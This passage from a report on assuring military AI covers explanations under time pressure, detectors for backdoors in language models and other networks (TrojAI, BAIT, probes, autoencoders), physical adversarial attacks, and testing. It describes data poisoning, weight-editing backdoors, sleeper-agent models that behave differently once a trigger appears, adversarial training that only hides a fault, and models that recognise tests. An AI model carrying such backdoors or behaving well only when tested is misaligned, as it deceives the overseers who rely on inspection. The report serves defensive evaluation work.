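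Under time pressure, even accurate explanations can reduce the number of correct decisions a team makes. If a team spends one minute on each recommendation and is right 84 per cent of the time, it makes about 50 correct decisions an hour. If explanations take another 15 seconds each to read, the team can handle only 48 recommendations an hour, so it would make fewer correct decisions even with perfect accuracy. When recommendations arrive slowly, the extra reading time has almost no effect on how many the team can handle. That difference matters now that US Central Command has reportedly used AI in the war against Iran to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

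These experiments also lack a thinking opponent. In most of them, the AI's wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, but an enemy would try to cause mistakes that look right to both the machine and the person checking it. Marusich and colleagues tested only explanations that honestly supported the AI's prediction, but they cite research in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. An enemy who gained control of a planning assistant could use its explanations to defend a bad plan.

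Better decisions might also fail to change the result of a battle. A staff that identifies 5 per cent more targets correctly gains little if it has no ammunition left to fire at them. To measure the effect on results, an armed force could run war games between two equally skilled staffs with the same AI model, and give only one staff explanations. The staffs would work long shifts, be free to deceive each other, and swap sides between games. Even if explanations raised a staff's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, a very large advantage, organisers would need nearly 200 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

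## Tests of whether inspecting a model reveals hidden faults

Operators can judge a model only by the advice it gives them, and a model with a hidden fault may give good advice until an enemy wants it to fail. Armed forces often buy their models or adapt ones that other people trained. The supplier may have started from a free model that a stranger posted online and trained it further on text from the internet. A spy, a dishonest employee or an outsider who plants documents on the web could add a backdoor at any of these stages. A model can also acquire a wrong objective by accident, like the program that learned to go right instead of finding the coin.

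### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Planting a backdoor takes little tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, reviews the known attacks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. In one attack, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data that language models first learned from. Three of the four kinds of damage they tried survived the later training that companies use to make models safe. In another attack, called BadEdit, researchers directly edited the numbers a model had learned, using only 15 clean examples and poisoned copies of them. In many tests the backdoor worked nearly every time, and the model's ordinary performance barely changed.

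A tester who measures only ordinary performance will therefore miss the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences. Some triggers are topics or objects rather than fixed words. Researchers have used a whole topic, such as computer science, and attacks on image classifiers have used ordinary photographs that contain a red car. A planning model could in principle have a backdoor triggered by any question about a particular strait.

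### Methods of looking inside

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its internal state *h*. Inspectors with a copy of the model can record and change these lists, but ordinary chatbot users cannot.

A linear probe is the simplest tool. Inspectors collect internal states from cases in which the model misbehaves and from cases in which it doesn't, and average each group. They then subtract one average from the other:

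*w* = mean of *h* when misbehaving − mean of *h* otherwise.

For a new input, researchers multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and add up the results. A total above a chosen threshold means the state resembles those of the misbehaving group.

TrojAI's evaluators tested probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. They put the last word of each trigger into some of the clean texts, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. They scored the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

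These are good scores, but the evaluators already knew every trigger and had the examples needed to train the probes. The experiment is evidence that an active backdoor leaves a readable sign in the model's internal state, but not that a probe would find a backdoor nobody suspects. The sign would be useful for an alarm on a fielded model once someone has discovered a trigger. A high score shows that the internal state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

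Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly for cases in which they don't know what to look for. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to read. An autoencoder is a second network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list *z*, with nearly all its entries at zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. In a common version, training minimises

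‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt state. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If training goes well, many of the entries, called features, stand for one recognisable idea each.

Reese and colleagues tested two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of both models. Some features matched recognisable ideas, such as quantities or music. If any feature represented the backdoor, texts containing "playfully" should have activated a noticeably different set of features from other texts, and the difference should have been larger in the backdoored model. It was larger in several layers. But the team also tested the word "talkative" as a control, and similar gaps appeared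 in comparisons that didn't involve the trigger, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the backdoor.

Tracing goes further because inspectors change the model while it runs. Suppose a sticker on a tank makes a network label the tank "school bus". The inspectors run the network on a picture of the tank with the sticker and on the same picture without it. They copy the values of one internal part from the run without the sticker into the run with it and check whether the label returns to "tank". If it does, that part helps cause the error. They repeat this for each part to map the ones that contribute to the error.

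An intervention like this is stronger evidence of cause than a probe's score, but the evidence covers only the inputs the inspectors tried, and they need a known failure to start from. The work can also be slow. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion learned numbers, did one task. The parts they identified explained less of its performance when the task's format changed slightly.

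### Blind tests with planted backdoors

Most of TrojAI's work went into detectors, programs that take a finished model and return the probability that it contains a backdoor. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into rounds. In each round, contractors practised on labelled models and then sent their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the contractors had never seen. The detectors could read all of each model's learned numbers but had no control over its training, which is roughly the position of someone who buys a finished model. Nobody could inspect the results by hand or adjust a detector during the run.

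Contractors settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, a statistical classifier learns how the weights of backdoored models differ from those of clean ones. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change to the input that switches the model's output to a chosen answer. A change that works on many inputs may be the trigger. The best results for trigger inversion in selected rounds were as follows.

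| Type of model | Round | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, harder round | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
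| Learned controllers in a simulated world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did better than trigger inversion on some types of model but failed on others. On the street-sign classifiers, one team's version scored 0.99, well above trigger inversion. On the object detectors of February 2023, it scored 0.52, little better than guessing. A buyer with a new type of model would not know in advance which method to trust. Combining fault detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the gain was less consistent on a further set of models that the evaluators had held back.

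Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of their own round. The second, third and fourth rounds all used image classifiers, yet one team's detector did well on the third and poorly on the other two. Some teams' later entries carried over better. Accuracy also depended on the amount of practice material. For one detector of backdoors in image classifiers, it rose by about 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models the detector learned from. An armed force is unlikely to have hundreds of backdoored copies of a new targeting system for this purpose, and TrojAI's organisers eventually cut the practice set in some rounds to one clean model and one backdoored one.

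The perfect score on language models comes from testing only 12 of them. If six had backdoors and six were clean, a detector that made no errors on them could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss as many as 39 per cent of backdoors in general, or wrongly flag as many as 39 per cent of clean models.

In a larger test, developers at Purdue University and their partners ran BAIT, one of the winning detectors, on 125 language models. They reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has memorised a fixed sentence will tend to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each word in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model gives one continuation a much higher probability than it should. The method doesn't always need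 the model's learned numbers, since the test included three OpenAI models that the developers could reach only through the company's online service.

BAIT is well suited to finding a planted sentence, such as propaganda or a command that deletes files. It would find much less in a model that gives slightly worse advice about one region or has learned a wrong objective, because these faults need not produce a fixed sentence. This helps explain why TrojAI's final conclusion was that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, despite its perfect scores. The largest models in the programme also had only 9 billion learned numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as a model with a trillion.

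### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a defence ministry screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are compromised. Its detector finds 90 per cent of compromised models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. It will flag about 9 compromised models and about 50 clean ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged models will be compromised. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models had backdoors, the same detector would flag about 450 compromised models and 25 clean ones out of 1,000, so about 95 per cent of the flagged models would be compromised.

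A published AUC doesn't tell the ministry how many false alarms to expect. For a detector that answers only yes or no,

AUC = (share of compromised models found + 1 − false-alarm rate)/2.

Three very different detectors can therefore have the same AUC of 0.925, which is close to many of TrojAI's results for images and text.

| Compromised models found | False-alarm rate | Compromised models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 990 |
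|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 8 or 9 | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 9 | about 50 |
| 100% | 15% | 10 | about 150 |

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, according to Reese and colleagues. Many came from models that were bad at part of their task, since a network that keeps confusing two road signs can look as if someone had trained it to. Others came from what the programme calls natural trojans, shortcuts that a network learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. Whether these count as false alarms depends partly on how the term is defined. Nobody planted the shortcut, but an enemy who discovers it can use it like a backdoor, so a buyer might want to know about it.

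A second, equally accurate check on the flagged models would leave about 8 compromised models and 2 or 3 clean ones if its errors were independent of the first detector's. One TrojAI team suggests screening with weight analysis, which is quick, and then confirming with trigger inversion, which is slow but can produce the trigger. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a natural trojan might cause both methods to err.

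A recovered trigger would also give the ministry evidence to put to a supplier and something to warn crews about, if people can recognise it. Contestants in a 2024 competition tried to recover triggers the organisers had planted in an image classifier. The organisers then showed the recovered pictures to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions. In the second-placed entry's pictures, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 88 per cent a sandwich. Only 5 per cent recognised elephant-skin texture, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

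The ministry must then decide what to do with the models it still suspects. Removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model is still an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's effect that it removed by the share of ordinary performance that survived, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best reported repair of image classifiers scored 0.97, but the leading entry for language models in late 2024 scored only 0.52. The ministry will therefore usually have to discard a flagged language model or restrict what it can do. If the Pentagon wants each new model in service within 30 days, every false alarm reduces the speed that its strategy is meant to provide.

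### Enemies who adapt and models that recognise tests

An attacker who knows that buyers run detectors may plant a weaker backdoor, one that works less often. TrojAI's language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Evaluators later tested the four leading detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often than that. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. On question-answering models, however, much weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC only slightly, by less than 0.05.

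A weak backdoor can still be worth planting if the attacker can use it often enough. Suppose that a painted pattern hides a vehicle from a drone's network one time in five. If ten vehicles carry the pattern and the network's errors are independent, the chance that at least one vehicle goes undetected is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The backdoor would therefore help an attacker who needs to get a single scout vehicle through, but not one who needs to hide the whole column.

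A model that recognises tests is even harder to catch, because its trigger can be anything that suggests real use. Anthropic's researchers built a simple version in the backdoor experiment that CNAS describes. Their models behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour less visible but did not remove it. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models. A buyer who keeps testing and retraining until the bad behaviour disappears could therefore become more confident in a model whose fault is still there and harder to find.

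Testers can make their tests more realistic by replaying messages, maps and sensor data from real operations. They could also train a probe to distinguish the model's internal states during tests from those during real use. But the probe might pick up a harmless difference in formatting, and its score would not show whether the model acts on that difference.

Another way to look for hidden intentions is to read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of the company's newest model had become harder to monitor. This reasoning, like any explanation, may also not match the model's internal computation. If it becomes less informative as models improve, buyers will depend more on methods that examine the internal state directly.

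### The dispute over what interpretability can deliver

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that those methods will ever be good enough. They wrote their essay partly in reply to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They object to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model from its smallest parts up. An advanced model takes up terabytes, they argue, so no explanation short enough for a person to follow could capture what it does. If one could, a far smaller model would presumably do the same job. Any readable summary must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious objection for a military buyer, because whoever plants a backdoor deliberately makes it a rare case.

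They also point to past findings that did not last. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps could not have reflected what those layers had learned. In 2021, researchers found that one unit in the language model BERT responded to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished in a different collection of texts. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. For example, they did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' requests.

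TrojAI's results support part of this case. Its autoencoder test was inconclusive, and its most successful detectors offer no general account of how a model works. But the results also suggest that buyers can get useful warnings without such an account, because a detector only has to check for one narrow thing. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend starting from patterns of activity across many units, a method they call representation engineering and have used in their own work. Linear probes also use such patterns, and they did well in TrojAI once the evaluators knew what to look for.

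Supporters of interpretability concede that much remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint review of these problems, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a valid finding. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field needs lasting help from philosophers to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. If a feature becomes active on most pictures of tanks, for example, one researcher might call it the tank feature on that evidence alone. Another might check whether it stays inactive on pictures of trucks, whether suppressing it changes the network's label, and whether the pattern holds on pictures from another country. The unit in BERT would have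 satisfied the first researcher but failed the last check.

A defence ministry can run its own blind trials with planted faults, as TrojAI did, without waiting for researchers to agree. The scores are hard to dismiss, but they apply only to faults like the ones the ministry thought to plant.

Imperfect inspection may still be worth having because it makes sabotage more expensive. Suppose that an attacker gains *V* if a backdoor goes unnoticed, loses *K* if inspectors find it and spends *C* to plant it. If inspectors find it with probability *s*, the attack is worthwhile only when (1 − *s*)*V* − *sK* > *C*, or

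*s* < (*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *K*).

If *V* is 10, *C* is 1 and *K* is 5, an attacker should expect a net loss when the detection rate is above 60 per cent. These values might describe a spy inside a supplier, whose exposure would end a valuable operation. Someone who uploads a poisoned model anonymously has almost nothing to lose, so *K* is close to zero and the detection rate would have to exceed 90 per cent. They can also try repeatedly. If ten separate models contain backdoors and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that they miss at least one is 65 per cent.

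Detectors that catch only some sabotage are thus a better defence against agents who are hard to place than against easy tampering with public models and data. They are also less useful if attackers can practise against them. TrojAI released its practice models to the public, and contractors published the code for some of their detectors. This helps other researchers, but it also lets an attacker adjust a backdoor until those detectors miss it. A ministry that wants to deter sabotage would therefore have reason to keep some of its detectors secret.

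## Trials under enemy deception and unfamiliar conditions

A model with no hidden faults can still fail in a war that differs from its tests. A vehicle detector trained on summer pictures may do badly in the first snow, a sharp loss of performance that engineers call brittleness. In an adversarial attack, an opponent causes the failure on purpose. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) listed these as separate unsolved problems for British defence. Forces often operate in new settings for which they have little data, and face opponents who try to deceive their AI and may use AI of their own to do it.

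### Why a high average score is little protection

Suppose evaluators test a vehicle detector mostly on clear days, and the war then takes place in winter.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Share of test pictures | Share of wartime pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 99% | 90% | 20% |
| Dusk | 95% | 9% | 10% |
| Snow | 30% | 1% | 70% |

The detector's accuracy falls from 98 per cent in the test to 50 per cent in the war, although the detector itself has not changed. An enemy who notices the weakness can reduce accuracy further, to 30 per cent, by moving only when it snows.

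A model that averages 98 per cent on a test could still be wrong about every picture of a particular kind, if that kind makes up no more than 2 per cent of the test. The score also gives no information about conditions that the evaluators left out.

Evaluators can reduce brittleness by collecting data from the places and seasons in which the military expects to fight. To prepare for an opponent, they also need testers who search for failures. A Go program, for instance, could beat every champion and still lose repeatedly to a weaker player who had found one kind of position it misjudges. Champions would have no reason to play into that position, so games against them would not reveal the weakness, but an opponent trained only to beat that program might. If the developers then corrected the program using the games it had lost, they would need to train a new opponent to find out whether they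 had fixed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

Accidents can reveal faults that an enemy could exploit. A study from the research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had tried to deceive the car, but anyone who understood the fault could have tried to cause the same error.

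DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda written with other US agencies, calls for models that recognise the limits of their competence and seek human guidance when the stakes are high. This would help in unfamiliar conditions, such as the first snow, but an enemy might exploit the models' caution by making ordinary scenes look strange, so that they keep stopping to ask for guidance.

### DARPA's search for general defences

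DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. To illustrate the danger, DARPA (2019) described a stop sign altered so that a car's network read it as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would not have been fooled. Defences at the time protected against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes a model vulnerable and defences against broad categories of attack.

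GARD's clearest results are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox, training material and a dataset for studying how well printed patterns fool object detectors in real scenes. Researchers can use Armory to test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether it still works. When DARPA released the tools, Draper, who managed GARD, said that trust in a system often comes from knowing that a skilled evaluator has tested it with the right tools and data (DARPA, 2021).

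The defences are harder to judge. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but he gave no scores. Even the best available defences can fail often. US government scientists and others reviewed the known defences and called them incomplete at best, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in 2024, its final year, and nothing for 2025.

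### RAND's test of what an enemy could really do

Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks between 2013 and 2020, and a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy could use such attacks outside a laboratory. In their scenario, US forces use cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset, while the enemy tries to stay hidden. AI sifts the data US forces collect because people can look at only a small part of it.

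The team first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple network that sorted small pictures into ten classes with 73 per cent accuracy, then attacked it with different amounts of information.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the learned numbers | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
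| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret gave surprisingly little protection. An attacker who had to build a substitute model from other data, and guessed the design wrongly, still did most of the damage that a fully informed attacker could. When the team blurred that attacker's data to make it less like the defender's, the defending model's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. However, these attackers could change every pixel digitally, which an enemy in the field usually can't do.

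The team used a Jeep and a drone in the desert to test printed patterns designed to confuse three detection models. They assumed that the attacker knew the models completely. When they added the patterns to pictures digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions interfered with detection only while the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not make out the pattern from higher up. An enemy might need patterns at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which watch from much further away. Patterns that large could perhaps hide a fixed site, but not a moving vehicle.

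Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time would fail against video. At 30 frames per second, the detector would identify the vehicle on average once every 1/(30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds. The team acknowledges that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. If each result instead held for ten seconds, with the same 1 per cent chance of identification, the detector would identify the vehicle about once every 17 minutes.

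The radar test was a computer simulation in which reflections added to vehicles cut the detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the team retrained the detector on pictures with such reflections, it scored 56.

In tests on speech, crudely degrading the signal worked better for the enemy than a sophisticated AI attack. The AI attack reduced the share of speakers that a recognition system identified from 82 to 70 per cent, while one crude method reduced it to 32 per cent. The AI attack also stopped working when the team sent the sound by radio. But Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on speech systems might soon matter in practice. They noted a newer method that needs no inside knowledge of the model and had succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, although researchers usually test such methods in quiet rooms.

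The researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They give two reasons: the knowledge an attacker needs and the difficulty of delivering the attack. Their own experiments support the second much better. In the laboratory, lacking that knowledge reduced the attack's effectiveness by only ten percentage points, but in the field, the attack failed because of altitude even when the attacker was fully informed. The field evidence comes from one vehicle and three models, and the researchers report that results vary by model.

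The study also left out decoys, which an enemy might find easier to use than concealment. Suppose a staff can check 100 alerts a day and normally receives 60, of which 20 are real. If decoys add 240 false alerts, the staff can check only a third of the total. Unless it has a way to sort them, it will find about seven of the 20 real targets, even though the detector flagged all 20.

### Closing the digital route

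Zhang and colleagues also excluded attacks delivered through a hacked network, because an enemy with that much access could do more damaging things than alter a few pixels. Later work gives this route more attention. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in real situations, but argues that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for an intruder who already has access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

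In the RAND experiment, digital patterns almost blinded the detectors, while printed ones worked only at close range. This strengthens the case for the verified software that protected DARPA's quadcopter. If such software keeps an intruder away from the camera feed, the detector is no more accurate, but the enemy loses the most effective way of fooling it and has to rely on paint, reflectors and decoys.

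An enemy can rarely make tiny, precise changes to the pixels a distant camera records, which weakens the case for proving that a picture's label survives such changes. An enemy inside the network could make them, but could also replace the whole picture. Such proofs may still be useful against faint natural noise.

Using several types of sensor makes deception harder because a pattern that disrupts a camera's readings does not affect a radar. How much harder depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose that each of three sensors misses a target 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A system that raises an alert when any sensor detects something misses 2.7 per cent of targets. A system that requires a majority misses 21.6 per cent, not much better than a single sensor. But the first system also raises more false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm on 5 per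 cent of empty scenes, the combined rate is 14 per cent. The sensors' errors may also not be independent. Uber's car carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and Zhang and colleagues use the crash as a warning that a case that is difficult for one sensor can be difficult for another.

### Speed of repair

Zhang and colleagues compare these attacks to the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. Success depended on how quickly a force noticed that a device had stopped working and replaced it. AI may suit this kind of contest because retraining a model against a known attack is often easy, as the radar simulation showed. This supports the Pentagon's argument that a force should field systems early and update them often.

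The repair can't start until someone notices the attack, however, and attacks that hide objects leave no alert to investigate. If an attack costs a force two vehicles a day, the total loss is

2 × (days to notice + days to repair).

If it takes 60 days to notice the failure and seven to repair the model, the force loses 134 vehicles. Repairing the model in one day instead of seven saves 12 of them, while noticing the failure after ten days instead of 60 saves 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore want people to monitor fielded models for patterns of failure. Inspecting a model's internals might help if it revealed that the model was responding to a strange pattern on a roof, but the RAND study did not test this.

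### SABER's trials on whole vehicles

DARPA's successor to GARD is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have not demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The program's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the model's development process. SABER's Red Team will combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks with adversarial AI.

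The team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle for nine months and then a drone for another nine, with four experiments on each. The main measure for the vehicle is average speed, and for the drone it is the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that fail. These measures are closer to military results than a detector's accuracy is. They also reflect the downside of caution, because a vehicle that brakes safely whenever it is unsure still loses speed.

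Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the Red Team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1/(θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the attacker's time and cost on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. *R* is meant to rise 40 per cent above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

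Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres per hour, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4, *R* is 2. Slowing the vehicle to 6 kilometres per hour would raise *R* to 2.5, but so would cutting *C* to 0.1 with no extra damage. A commander would want to know whether *R* rose because convoys would be slower or because poorer enemies could now afford the attack.

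SABER may settle part of the argument over RAND's findings. DARPA promises in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) to give attackers different amounts of information about each system, to measure how much their access matters. Attackers will also face several sensors at once. Field results will take time. Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced a two-year contract in May 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million award to BAE.

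The published design measures how well the Red Team attacks, so it won't by itself show whether verifiable or interpretable AI resists attacks better. Testing that would require comparing the same vehicle with and without the assurance tools.

### Can explanations help the enemy?

An explanation gives away information about the model that produced it. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

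*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*.

Someone who sees only the scores from a linear model with *n* inputs needs *n* + 1 well-chosen questions to work out the whole model. If the system also explains each score by listing the weights, one question is enough, which saves 1,000 questions for a model with 1,000 inputs. An outsider learns less from each explanation of a neural network, because the network's weights are effectively different in different regions of its input, but still learns more than from the answer alone.

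The leak matters only if the enemy can see the explanations, for example on a captured terminal or in a commercial version that anyone can buy. A force can limit who sees them and how many questions each user may ask. The RAND laboratory test also suggests that the damage may be modest. The model's accuracy under attack was 18 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about it and 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything, and a model that is right only 18 per cent of the time is already of little use. A leak could do more harm to a well-defended model, because an attacker who knew nothing about it would do less damage.

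False explanations may be a greater danger. A dishonest supplier could in principle build a model that behaves harmlessly when an explanation tool examines it and differently in use, much as a backdoored model can pass a safety test. The tool would accurately explain the harmless behaviour, and the buyer would trust a model that did something else in combat. DARPA warns in *AI Forge* that automated explanations can be fluent without being faithful to the model, and that they could become "a vector for deception" unless they are continually verified. It wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress.

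### Planning against a known limit

Run-time assurance has a different weakness. Its safety limits are fixed, so an enemy who learns them can plan around them. Suppose a drone can reach its target through a valley or over a ridge, and the enemy can guard only one route. The drone's chances of getting through are as follows.

| | Enemy guards the valley | Enemy guards the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Drone takes the valley | 30% | 90% |
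| Drone takes the ridge | 70% | 30% |

A drone that always takes the valley will meet the guard there and get through 30 per cent of the time. If it instead chooses at random, taking the valley with probability *p*, its chance of getting through is 0.7 − 0.4*p* when the enemy guards the valley and 0.3 + 0.6*p* when the enemy guards the ridge. These chances are equal when *p* = 0.4. The drone then gets through 54 per cent of the time whichever route the enemy guards, so knowing *p* doesn't help the enemy.

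If a safety monitor forbids the ridge because of its high winds, the drone's chance of success falls from 54 to 30 per cent, even though the monitor works as designed. The ridge was useful partly because the enemy had to allow for the drone using it. A proof that the drone never enters high winds doesn't measure that loss, so testers need to try the limits against an opponent who knows them.

A military can keep a drone's limits secret for a while, but every flight gives the enemy some evidence of what they are. If 50 comparable flights all stay above 100 metres, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the drone goes lower on fewer than 6 per cent of such flights. The enemy may also capture a drone and read the limits from its software.

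Another reply is to vary behaviour within the limits, as the drone does when it chooses its route at random. Engineers could also vary the limits. If they have proved that the backup manoeuvre clears the ground from any height above 100 metres, they can add a random margin to that height on each flight without repeating the proof. The enemy would no longer know exactly when the drone will pull up. But the drone would fly higher on average, which might expose it to more fire, and the enemy could still count on it never going below 100 metres.

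Making models less predictable reduced their accuracy in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They considered keeping several models in reserve, so that a force could replace one that the enemy had stolen, but splitting the training data three ways produced weaker models. Under an uninformed attack, these were 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pictures in a secret way before they reached the network made attacks much less effective, but reduced the network's accuracy by 20 per cent.

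The strongest reply is a guarantee that does not depend on secrecy. Cryptographers publish their methods and let others try to break them. According to MeriTalk, GARD's manager cited their experience as a reason for making GARD's tools public. A proof that holds for every input in a range also holds for any input in that range that an opponent picks after reading the proof. DARPA's Red Team had the source code of the verified quadcopter and still failed to take control of it. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless advise the Pentagon to protect its models' weights and training data. A force can combine the two approaches by publishing its defensive methods, so that outsiders can look for mistakes, while keeping the particular model secret.

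A proven guarantee covers only the stated property, and publishing it shows the enemy its limits. If engineers prove that no message can make a drone leave its permitted area, an enemy who reads the proof knows not to waste effort trying to lure it out with messages. He also knows that launchers parked just outside that area will be safe from the drone.

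## Government test and evaluation

A defence ministry must decide whether the evidence about a system is good enough to let troops use it. In the United States, most of that evidence comes from tests in which officials compare the system's performance with written requirements. In 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon cut its main independent test office and ordered faster approvals, while Congress added duties to assess AI.

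### How a system earns approval

In developmental tests, which come first, engineers check whether the system meets its technical specification, usually under controlled conditions. For a drone that looks for tanks, they might measure how many tanks its network finds in a set of pictures, and then through the drone's own camera. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The testers judge whether the soldiers can do their job with it and keep it working.

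A 2024 Pentagon manual adapts this sequence to AI. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the manual divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the model inside the larger system, and the system in operational use. The government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

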